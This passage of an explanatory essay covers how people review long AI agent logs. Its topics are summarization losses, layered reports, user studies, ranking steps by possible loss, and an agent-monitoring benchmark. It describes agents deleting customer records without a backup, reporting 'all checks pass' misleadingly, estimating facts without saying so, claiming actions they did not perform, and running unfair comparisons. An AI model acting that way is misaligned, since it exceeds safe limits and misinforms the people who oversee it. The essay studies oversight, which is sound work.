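1. A program cuts the 1,200 steps into 60 pieces of 20 steps, about 15,000 words each.
2. The model summarizes each piece separately.
3. The model merges the 60 summaries in groups of ten, which leaves six.
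4. The model merges the six into one report.

Splitting a log helps because each piece is short enough for the model to read well, and no piece is in the middle of a million tokens. In one test by Yang, Yoon and colleagues, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 10.3 points below the average of the rest. When the model summarized pieces and merged the summaries, the difference shrank to 2.0 points.

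*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) describes how Anthropic used the method to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model summarizes individual interactions, then combines those summaries into an overview of how a customer is using the system. Human reviewers use the results to decide what to examine. This can reveal a click farm, where each click is harmless and only the pattern is suspicious. Merging summaries works for that purpose because it brings out patterns, but the morning reviewer needs to find a single bad step, which merging is likely to remove.

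The loss is easy to estimate. If a fact has a 0.8 chance of surviving each of the three rounds, its chance of reaching the report is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If a reviewer needs ten facts, about five would reach the reviewer. To give each fact a 90% chance of getting through all the rounds, each round would have to keep it with probability 0.965.

Assuming that a fact has the same chance of surviving every round is a simplification. If every summary is 250 words long, the first round shortens the text 60-fold, the second tenfold and the third sixfold, so the first should lose the most. But in the later rounds, a fact can lose its place to the most notable facts from other pieces.

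Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the rounds are independent, so that surviving one round doesn't change a fact's chance of surviving the next. The work of Trienes and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this, since a model with stable priorities will tend to keep the same kinds of facts each time. In the extreme case, the model drops its lowest-priority 20% of facts in the first round and nothing afterwards, so 80% survive. But 80% is an average across all facts, and if ordinary-looking deletions were always in the dropped 20%, step 641 would have no chance of surviving.

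An agent can lose facts in the same way when summaries replace older parts of its input during a long run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls this compaction and announces a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve earlier material. After several compactions, the agent can write its final message only from what remains in its input or what it looks up again.

### Ways to lose less

None of the studies above tested remedies on agents' logs, so the argument for each remedy is based on other kinds of text and on arithmetic.

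**Overlapping pieces** help when two steps matter only in combination. In the invented run, the agent looked for a backup at step 630, found none, and deleted the records at step 641. With pieces of 20 steps, the search falls in piece 32 and the deletion is the first step of piece 33, so the two facts could appear together only at the merge. If each fact has a 0.8 chance of reaching the merge, both reach it with probability 0.64. Starting a new piece every ten steps nearly doubles the number of pieces, to 119, but still separates steps 630 and 641. Starting one every five steps would put them in the same piece, but would require about four times the original amount of reading. Giving the model a short running note from the earlier pieces would require less reading, though the model might leave the failed search out of the note.

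**Shuffling the order** should spread position bias across the log, but the order carries meaning. For example, a backup can't restore a file that was deleted before the backup was made. The program could shuffle the 60 summaries before merging them if each one keeps its step numbers. Wright and colleagues tried shuffling during training, which reduced the bias in some models but lowered the quality of the quoted evidence. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's quotations that matched the source exactly was 78% after normal training and 55% after shuffled training.

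**Repeated passes** by the same model with the same instructions will probably leave out much the same things, so it makes more sense to change the instructions. If a fact has a 0.512 chance of reaching the report, two independent attempts would raise the chance that at least one report contains it to 0.76, and three would raise it to 0.88. The passes are no more independent than the rounds, so the actual gain is probably smaller. Each extra reading of the log costs about $12 at Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens.

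**Asking a fixed question of every piece** of the log is the most useful change, because it lets the reviewer decide what counts as important. Instead of "summarize these steps", the instruction might be "list every command that deleted or changed data, with the step number, the number of records and the rule for choosing them". A program, rather than a model, can then combine the 60 answers into a table. Each fact can be lost at only one step, so at the same rate it survives with probability 0.8 instead of 0.51, and a direct question should improve on that rate.

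Docent, a transcript-reading tool that the research lab Transluce released in 2025, lets a user describe a behaviour, such as an agent cheating on a task. A model then searches a collection of agent transcripts for examples, and the user can open the passages it cites.

Asking a model fixed questions can fail in mundane ways. *Stan* (2026), an account of a course assistant for thermodynamics, describes a small model that had to extract items such as points of confusion from lecture transcripts. A default setting silently cut each transcript to about its first 15%, and the only outward sign was that the analysis took about two seconds instead of 60. When given the whole transcript, the model often returned exactly eight items, as if that number were required, and for one lecture it listed the same confusion 28 times in a row.

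The program should record how much text reached the model, and the instruction should explicitly allow "none" as an answer. The model should give step numbers, and the program should copy the entries from the log, because models quote inaccurately. In tests by Wright and colleagues, only 11% of GPT-4o mini's quotations were exact.

Asking only about deletions won't reveal an email sent to the wrong customer. The company would need a fixed list of questions about deletions, outgoing messages, payments and permission changes, plus an open question about anything unexpected. It could save money by combining them in one instruction, but the model in *Stan* did badly when it had to extract, classify and filter in a single step. Asking the five questions separately would cost about $60 a night.

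## Layered summaries that open onto the full log

A model that answers five good questions about every piece of the log will still leave out nearly everything else. One remedy is to let readers open the rest from the summary. Progressive disclosure means showing readers a little first and more detail only when they ask for it. Drill-down means moving from a statement in a summary to the log entries behind it. If "312 records" in the morning report were a link, the reviewer could click it to see the command the agent ran at step 641.

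### Where the idea comes from

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace the idea to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to early word processors, where hiding the advanced controls let beginners learn with fewer mistakes. The best-known version for large collections of data is Shneiderman's rule in *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand."

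Shneiderman called the rule only a starting point. His full list of tasks people perform with data adds three more: relating items, keeping a history of one's actions, and extracting part of the data. In the overnight log, a filter could show only the deletions, and another tool could link the failed search for a backup at step 630 to the deletion at step 641. A summary with a single link to the whole log gives readers an overview and the details, but no way to filter the steps or see how they relate.

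Springer and Whittaker applied progressive disclosure to explanations of how an algorithm reached its result. They built a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up weights for individual words. In the first of two studies, 74 people used two versions of the program, one that showed only the overall rating and one that also coloured each word according to its contribution. Both versions ran the same model. Beforehand, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 over which version they would use again.

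Some people found the colours distracting. Others objected to particular words, including one person who had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain version wrongly said that it took the whole context into account.

In the second study, some of the 12 students saw the coloured words only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student wanted to press it again for further explanation. This led Springer and Whittaker to propose showing information in stages: the rating, a sentence of explanation, the most influential words, the other words, and a description of the model or its data. They did not test this design.

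They suggest that users may benefit from a simple first view that hides possible errors while they form a rough idea of how the system works. This makes sense for someone learning to use a program, but a reviewer needs to see the errors. People liked the plain rating partly because it didn't show the program's mistakes, and they might like a short report on an agent's run for the same reason.

### Four layers for the overnight run

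A layered report on the customer database might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Deleted 312 customer records as duplicates. Found no backup beforehand. All checks passed, but they tested only the format of the remaining records." | up to 50 | 13 seconds |
| Decisions and assumptions | "Treated records with the same surname and postcode as one customer (step 641)." "Did not compare email addresses." | 500 | 2 minutes |
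| Steps by phase | Twelve phases, with what the agent did in each and which steps changed data | 3,000 | 12.5 minutes |
| Log | All 1,200 steps, uncut | 900,000 | 62.5 hours |

Each statement in the upper layers links to the steps that support it, so the reviewer can go straight from the matching rule to step 641.

The upper three layers take up 3,550 of the 4,800 words the reviewer has time to read, which leaves room for fewer than two steps of the log. A reviewer who skips the phases has time for five or six steps. Either way, the upper layers have to point to the right steps, because the reviewer has time to open only a few.

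Researchers have built similar displays. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes DiLLS, a system that shows developers an agent's overall plan and status first, then its actions and individual operations. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents a panel that arranges a coding agent's steps as a tree and links them to the rest of the interface. One participant said the linking "lets me quickly locate the step I want to view". This helps someone who already knows which step to look for, but the morning reviewer doesn't know that.

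### "The full log is one click away"

The usual defence of a short report is that it is safe because anyone who doubts it can open the full log. Under Rule 1006, opposing lawyers have every reason to do so. For the link to protect an ordinary reviewer, four things have to be true:

1. The summary gives the reviewer a reason to look further.
2. The reviewer looks.
3. The link leads to the right evidence.
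4. The reviewer can read and understand what is there.

If each of these holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, all four hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The reviewer would then miss the evidence about a third of the time, even with a fairly good report. "Duplicates cleaned, all checks pass" fails at the first of the four, so linking it to the log would help very little.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on these premises, from three small studies. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents.

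### The aquarium task

The researchers first watched people use the existing interface. Participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

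In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. The researchers didn't count that assumption as an error unless the participant had specified otherwise, so ten of twelve is a generous score.

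These figures measure both reviewing and correcting, since a person could spot a problem and still fail to get the agent to fix it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a separate comparison of ways to oversee such agents. In that comparison, the method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Three shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next gave people finished runs and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They compared three designs, which they made by hand for each run:

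- Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- Citation explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- Specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
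| Right answers accepted | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Specification did best on both kinds of answer, but people spent over two minutes longer on it. Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants detected only six more errors with the best design than with the worst. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. Eight of the participants had taken part in the earlier study.

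On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI display least, but those asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first. They seem to have wanted the detail available without having to read it.

### The combined design

For the last study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and put the Specification next to the full log. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary display for four and the new one for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer. (The second row below follows from the published figures.)

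| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. They detected the same number of errors as before, somewhat faster, and were more confident about the ones they missed.

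Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores and applies a correction for small samples. For confidence after a missed error:

g = (4.82 − 3.64) ÷ 1.34 × 0.96 = 0.85

An effect above 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but this one is based on 11 missed errors with each display, some of them missed by the same people, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.01 to 1.88. For the time taken to detect an error, g was −0.65 (interval −1.54 to 0.12), so the new display may not have saved any time. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the new display may have improved accuracy substantially.

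I would treat the overconfidence as a serious warning and the exact number as a rough guess. The study may also have missed a difference between the displays, because participants could use the web and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Where the chain breaks

Many participants in the aquarium study concentrated on the final answer, and some checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. An estimated ticket price looks much like a real one, so it gave them no reason to check. A second model could give users a reason by searching the log for choices the agent made without reporting them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices of this kind and locate the evidence a user would need to verify them.

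People who notice a problem don't always check it. One participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website" and decided to trust it anyway. The full log was on the same screen as the three shorter displays, but people using those displays referred to it only 14 times in 105 judgments, and half of the people never used it. All 12 people in the last study used the log at some point, perhaps because the checklist now linked straight into it. The tasks and people were different, so this is only a hint that direct links help.

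People may look even less outside an experiment. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning, or gave up on it, because it took too long or contained too much. How closely they followed an agent depended on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. *From Watching to Steering* similarly found that some users cared mainly about the outcome while others inspected the steps often. The company could require the reviewer to open the deletion command before accepting the work, but people tend not to read routine prompts.

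In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant did read the log and believed the agent's statement that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The link needed to lead to the cart itself instead of the agent's description of it. In the overnight run, a link from the deletion should open the command and a few deleted records, each next to the record the agent kept.

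A link also can't lead to something the agent never looked at. One participant complained that citations make readers follow the agent's path, when other sources might have led to a different answer.

The log beneath the summary should also be readable. Nine of the 12 participants in the aquarium study found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to understand. *From Review to Reuse* reports that developers in the research behind DiLLS had the same trouble with raw logs. Step 641 alone is 750 words, which would take the reviewer about three minutes to read. The link should therefore open at the command, with the database output collapsed but easy to expand, as Claude Code collapses long output.

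### Sensible processes and green check marks

When people accepted a wrong answer in the comparison of three displays, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." That is a good reason to approve a plan but not to accept the answer, because an agent can follow a good plan and still copy the wrong price from the right website. A flowchart of the overnight run would show a search for duplicates, a deletion and a round of checks, which is roughly what a careful person would do. It would not show that one of those steps used a bad matching rule.

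Showing the process is still useful because it can reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error after noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether the writer of a review had a child. Participants also had trouble when the process wasn't shown, and one said that the context in the Specification was "very torn apart". The report should therefore include the phases, but a reviewer who finds them sensible has checked only the plan.

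Green check marks have a similar problem because the researchers based them on the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the requirement got a green check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the marks contributed to the misplaced confidence, although they didn't test them separately. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident".

A check mark also doesn't show who checked what. In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, Edward Tufte objects to red, yellow and green ratings on government slides for a related reason. He recommends giving the evidence or the number first and adding the coloured judgment separately. In the overnight report, "tested the format of the remaining records, but not whether the deleted ones were duplicates" would be harder to misread than a green check next to "database valid".

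Even participants who did check often chose the parts that were easiest to verify. Nine of the 12 people in the last study checked things like arithmetic, and they often missed errors elsewhere.

### Assumptions and things the agent could not find

Participants were much more positive about the lists of assumptions. In one participant's task, which involved dogs, the new display showed that the agent had chosen the most common breed. The participant said that finding such assumptions in the ordinary display meant reading a lot of text. Two people who used the Specification found errors through its listed assumptions.

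Stating an assumption in the report is useful because the reader may know something that the agent doesn't. An experienced salesperson could reject "Treated records with the same surname and postcode as one customer" in seconds. The reviewer doesn't have to suspect an error, follow a link to the log or read database output, because the questionable choice is already in the report.

Reporting what the agent failed to find works similarly. A note such as "Youth price not found; used an estimate" might have alerted the three people who missed the estimate in the aquarium task. One participant ranked the Specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other two designs conveyed what the participant considered unjustified confidence. The combined design used a yellow question mark to distinguish finding no evidence from finding contrary evidence. The failed search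 for a backup in the overnight run is another case of the agent not finding something.

Participants liked these lists, but there is little evidence that the lists help people find errors. People detected no more wrong answers with the combined design, which included them. Participants said that assumptions would be more useful in daily life than in the study, which is plausible, because people have few preferences about a task that somebody else invented. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, whereas an agent would leave out any assumption it didn't realise it was making. Two participants worried that a short or empty list meant the overview was missing details.

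### The Columbia slide

The bad decision that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is hard to blame on a missing caveat, because the decisive caveat was on the page that managers saw.

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers from the contractor Boeing assessed the possible damage and briefed NASA, which concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. *The Columbia Evidence*, a magazine article reposted on Tufte's website, recounts that he was aghast at Boeing's slides, which buried important findings in subheadings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited his analysis in its final report and singled out one slide as pivotal.

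The title of that slide was *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*. "Conservatism" meant that Crater, the program Boeing used to estimate damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, had predicted deeper damage than the tests produced. The title sounds reassuring, but the last line, at the lowest of several levels of bullet points, read "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". The ramp was the part of the tank's insulation that had come off, so the engineers' estimate made the foam 640 times as large as the pieces in the tests. Later analysis put the figure closer to 400, but either way the tests were almost no guide to what had happened to the wing. Tufte suggested that a better title would have called the models irrelevant, based on the data.

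The caveat was already on the same page as the title, so a drill-down could not have brought it closer. The title gave readers no reason to look for the caveat, and nothing connected the title to the line that undermined it. A manager who reached that line had to work out that "ramp" referred to the foam that had hit the wing. The line above it warned that the flight was "significantly outside of test database", but the word was little help because the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times for very different things.

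The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes at one meeting. For the next meeting, held by the managers in charge of the mission, a manager condensed it to three minutes and left out the uncertainties.

A clearer slide might not have changed the managers' minds. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They also had a schedule to keep and had turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing. Tufte's broader attack on PowerPoint is open to dispute too. One reader, commenting on Tufte's *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"* (2003), pointed out that other programs make bullet-laden slides just as easily. But the case still shows that a report isn't safe just because it includes a caveat somewhere.

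In 2004, the head of NASA's Engineering and Safety Center said that the agency's engineering organisations needed to go back to writing reports. Tufte advised a NASA group that estimated shuttle risks to use a kind of layered report, with one large sheet that ranked the risks and gave the background beside each estimate, and more detailed sheets behind it. When he later reviewed a 2006 slide presentation on the foam problem, he found that the main slides lacked numbers and units, while the back-up slides had more of them and were better reasoned.

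Tufte's large sheet puts each estimate on the same layer as the grounds for it, and the same rule would help with caveats. A fact that would change how a reader understands a claim should appear next to that claim, even if the supporting details are in a much lower layer. The Columbia slide would have needed the 640-fold difference in its title. In the overnight report, "all checks passed" needs the words "but they tested only the format" in the same sentence.

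If the writer applied this rule to every caveat, the verdict would turn back into a long report. The writer has to move up only the caveats that could change the reviewer's decision. The missing backup belongs in the verdict because it affects whether the company can undo the deletion, but a network timeout that the harness fixed by itself can stay in the log.

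## Choosing which steps to highlight by their possible consequences

A person or program has to pick the missing backup and the deletion out of 1,200 steps before a report can put them next to each other. A step is consequential if an error in it could cause serious loss or change what the result means.

A step can be consequential without being wrong, as the deletion at step 641 would be even if all 312 records had been duplicates. Dropping incomplete records from an analysis is often reasonable, but *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* points out that it can change which population the analysis describes, so the user should hear about it.

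Several other properties are easy to confuse with consequence:

- **Rarity.** The night's only network timeout is unusual and harmless. Deletions are common in a clean-up job, and one of them removed 312 customers.
- **Difficulty.** An agent may need forty attempts to read a date column and only one to delete a customer.
- **Novelty.** The agent may use a charting tool for the first time without risk, and do damage with a script it has run for months.
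- **Visible failure.** *From Watching to Steering* describes a user who found three errors marked in red. The first had no effect on the rest of the run.

A step's rarity, difficulty or novelty can still be a sign that it is wrong, which is why some software searches logs for statistical anomalies. But these traits are a poor guide to how much harm an error would do.

A step's usefulness as evidence is also different from the seriousness of its possible consequences. *HANSEL* (2026) marked the steps a person would need to trace the final answer in 96 runs by web-browsing agents. On average, these made up only 3.09 of 12.26 steps. A report that explains where an answer came from can therefore leave out most of the log. But the other steps included failed interactions and abandoned searches, so a report that selected steps this way could easily omit the overnight agent's failed search for a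 backup.

### Furnas's degree of interest

*Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) gave the first formal rule for choosing what to show from a large structure. Furnas had noticed that people describe nearby things in detail and distant things only in outline. When he asked people to list ten US states that a newly arrived child should know, Texans and New Jerseyans both named California and New York, then added their own neighbours. Newspapers similarly printed local stories and only the most important distant ones.

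Furnas turned this into a formula:

degree of interest = prior importance − distance from the reader's focus

A display then shows every item whose score reaches a chosen threshold. In a structure with levels, such as an outline, Furnas measured an item's importance by how close it is to the top, and distance by the number of links between two items. Suppose the overnight log has three levels (the run, its twelve phases and their steps) and the reader is looking at step 641.

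| Item | Importance | Distance | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 641 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| The phase it belongs to | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| The run as a whole | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Other steps in that phase | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| The other eleven phases | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Steps in other phases | −2 | 4 | −6 |

A threshold of −2 shows only the path from the run down to step 641. Lowering it to −4 adds the neighbouring steps and the names of the other phases, and −6 shows everything.

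Furnas tested such views on 20 people, who had to say which of two places came first in an unfamiliar classification of plants. They were right 52% of the time with two ordinary views, which is about chance, and 75% of the time with two fisheye views. He attributed the difference to the fisheye views containing the structural information the task required. The test involved navigation and did not require anyone to find an error.

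The formula helps a reader who already has a focus, but the morning reviewer starts without one. Jakobsen and Hornbæk divide it into a part that doesn't depend on what the user is doing and a part that does. Only the first part is available before the reviewer starts reading, and in the table it is −2 for all 1,200 steps. Furnas allowed designers to set each item's importance separately. If the failed search for a backup fell in another phase, raising its importance from −2 to 0 would raise its interest from −6 to −4, and it would appear alongside the names of the phases. The formula doesn't specify how to choose an item's importance.

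### Ranking steps by what a check could save

One way to choose it is to estimate how much loss a reviewer could prevent by checking the step. This requires four estimates:

- p, the probability that the step is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong and nobody notices
- r, the chance that this reviewer would catch the error
- t, the minutes the check would take.

Checking the step saves p × L × r on average. Because the reviewer has a fixed number of minutes, the steps to check first are those that save the most per minute:

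score = p × L × r ÷ t

L should include only losses that the reviewer can still prevent in the morning. If the agent has emailed the wrong customer, nobody can unsend the message, though an apology may limit the damage.

With invented figures for three steps from the overnight run:

| Step | p | L | r | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of customer records | 0.05 | $10,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 200 |
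| Check run on the wrong copy | 0.3 | $3,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 90 |
| Edit to a settings file | 0.2 | $200 | 0.9 | 1 | 36 |

The deletion ranks first even though it is the least likely of the three to be wrong. Its score means that each minute spent reviewing it saves $200 on average.

The score also indicates when to stop. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works out when a human review is worth its cost, c:

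q < 1 − r_H − c/L

Here q is the probability that an item is correct and r_H is the probability that it is still wrong after review. In the terms used above, q is 1 − p and r_H is p × (1 − r), so the condition reduces to p × L × r > c. A step is worth checking if its score exceeds the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time. At $1 a minute, all three steps qualify easily. Suppose a cosmetic change has a 10% chance of a $5 error, and a one-minute check has a 90% chance of detecting it. The change scores 0.45, so it does not qualify.

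Reviewing the highest-scoring steps first can waste time when they don't all fit in the minutes available. With five minutes, the reviewer would check the deletion, have no time for the check on the wrong copy, and move on to the settings edit, saving $436 on average. Spending all five minutes on the check on the wrong copy would save $450. When there are only a few steps, a program can try every combination to find the one that saves the most. With hundreds of short steps, the best combination usually saves only slightly more than taking the highest scores first.

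Checking one step twice can also be more useful than checking another step once. If the reviewer checks the deletion and finds nothing wrong, the probability that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 1%. A second check with the same 0.8 chance of catching an error would then score about 42, more than the settings edit. The same reviewer would probably miss the same error again, which is a reason to ask a colleague to do the second check.

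### How far to trust the scores

Small changes to the estimates can change the order.

| What changes | New score | New order |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion is wrong with probability 0.02 | Deletion: 80 | Check, deletion, settings |
| A good backup cuts the deletion's loss to $500 | Deletion: 10 | Check, settings, deletion |
| The reviewer doesn't know the customers, so r falls to 0.3 | Deletion: 75 | Check, deletion, settings |
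| The settings control who can read customer data, so L rises to $2,000 | Settings: 360 | Settings, deletion, check |
| A link to the tested copy cuts the check to 2 minutes | Check: 225 | Check, deletion, settings |

Few companies know whether an agent's deletions go wrong 2% or 5% of the time, and loss estimates depend on who makes them. A step that scores 200 is therefore not reliably riskier than one that scores 90. The rule is better at separating the top of the list from the bottom, because losses range from a few dollars to many thousands, and an error of two or three times rarely matters across that range.

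Multiplying estimates into one score can give a deadly failure the same priority as a minor one. Car makers used to rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example in which two failures both score 240. The first, rated 10, 8 and 3, can kill the customer if inspectors miss it, but they usually catch it. The second, rated 3, 8 and 10, is a frequent minor annoyance that inspectors seldom catch. The industry's 2019 handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table that gives severity the most weight. Even before that, engineers had to act on any failure rated 9 or 10 for severity, whatever its score.

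The ranking rule avoids part of this problem because it multiplies probabilities and dollars, which have real units, instead of ratings. But a step with a huge L can still score low if its p is small enough. The old engineering safeguard would work well here too. The report would include any step whose possible loss exceeds a set amount, regardless of its score. If that amount were $5,000, the report would include the deletion even if p were 0.001 and the score only 4.

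The factor r has a different drawback, because it lowers the ranking of errors that the reviewer would struggle to catch. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong. Their version multiplies the risk of error by its impact and by how easily the evidence allows a correction, then divides by cost. They ranked the answers and assumed a reviewer had time to check 144.

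The top 144 answers were almost all wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by the full formula. About 43 of the errors selected by risk had a definite correction in the evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by the formula. But the formula also left more severe errors unreviewed, selecting nearly all the altered numbers and none of the 60 answers that stretched a finding beyond its scope, although Park and colleagues had rated the stretched findings twice as serious. They set those ratings themselves and used fixed rules instead of human reviewers, so the results illustrate how the formula behaves and don't measure any reviewer's actual performance.

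If r is low for the overnight run, the company should find another reviewer. If a database administrator can't tell which customers are duplicates, the salesperson who can should review the deletion.

### AgentMonBench and the behaviour graph

The ranking rule needs a list of candidate steps, and on a long run a model would probably have to draw it up. AgentMonBench, the October 2026 benchmark from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tests how well models do this. It has three sets of 100 software tasks. The model under test is called the monitor.

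- In **SpecGAP**, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from project documents and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specify, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- In **SilentSwap**, they made five changes to each project that contradict its documents but pass its existing tests. One such change replaces exact matching with matching by meaning.
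- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor reads the log up to just before the objection and has to name that decision. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Only FeedbackTrace tests monitors on logs. The other two sets test whether they can compare code with a document.

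The researchers also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which reorganises the material before the monitor reads it. For a log, a fixed program does this in three stages:

1. It cuts the log into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call with its result. Every piece keeps its original wording and position.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to the same user request into a "behaviour", made up of the demand, the actions and the agent's response. To match them, it relies on explicit links such as call identifiers and replies.
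3. It groups behaviours into tasks, and links tasks that follow or explicitly refer to one another.

For code, the program instead groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it. None of these stages calls a language model, so the program doesn't paraphrase anything or drop it for seeming unimportant, and the same log always produces the same graph. On the overnight run, it would group the request to remove duplicates, the deletion command and the words "duplicates cleaned", but the monitor would still have to notice that something was wrong.

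The table shows one score from each set, first with the original material and then with the graph. A perfect score is 1.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing rules identified | SilentSwap: changes located | FeedbackTrace: decision identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
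| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph raised 22 of these 24 scores. It helped most with locating changes in code and only modestly with logs.

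Even when using the graph, three of the monitors, Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each missed or only partly identified 55 to 59 of the 100 decisions on FeedbackTrace according to one judging model, and 65 or 66 according to another. In every one of those cases, the relevant log entries were in the monitor's input, but the monitor failed to identify the decision as important, so better retrieval alone would not have helped.

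FeedbackTrace is also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the monitor is told that every log contains a decision worth raising. In a separate test, half of the 100 logs contained no such decision. GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of the logs with one and 16% of those without. At those rates, if one run in ten contained such a decision, only about 27% of the runs it flagged would contain one. Luna flagged 94% and 84% respectively, which is close to flagging everything.

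Without the graph, the three monitors did worse on longer logs, citing at least one correct piece of evidence for 67% of the shortest logs and 42% of the longest. The longest group had a median of about 86,000 tokens, while the overnight log has 1.2 million. The researchers ran all eight monitors with little or no reasoning before the answer, so these scores may understate what the same models can do. The benchmark is also limited to decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

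### Harmless steps that add up

Scoring steps one at a time fails when the harm is spread over many of them. Suppose the overnight agent had deleted the 312 customers one by one. Each deletion would put about $32 at risk and score 0.05 × 32 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.64. At $1 a minute, none of the deletions would be worth checking, although together they would still put $10,000 at risk.

The remedy is to score related steps as a group. All 312 deletions depend on one matching rule, so a single two-minute check covers them and the group scores 200 again. Grouping by command and by rule would catch this case but not every one, because steps of different kinds that are harmless individually can also cause harm together.

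*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* includes a subtler example from a test in which the researchers attached the behaviour graph to the coding agent Codex. The task was to compare two methods of training a model. Codex trained once with the first method, then tried dozens of settings for the second and kept the best. Each trial was fine on its own, but together they made the comparison unfair. With the graph and a set of review instructions, Codex reported that the improvement might come from the extra tuning, whereas without them it recommended the second method.

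### Early assumptions and late damage

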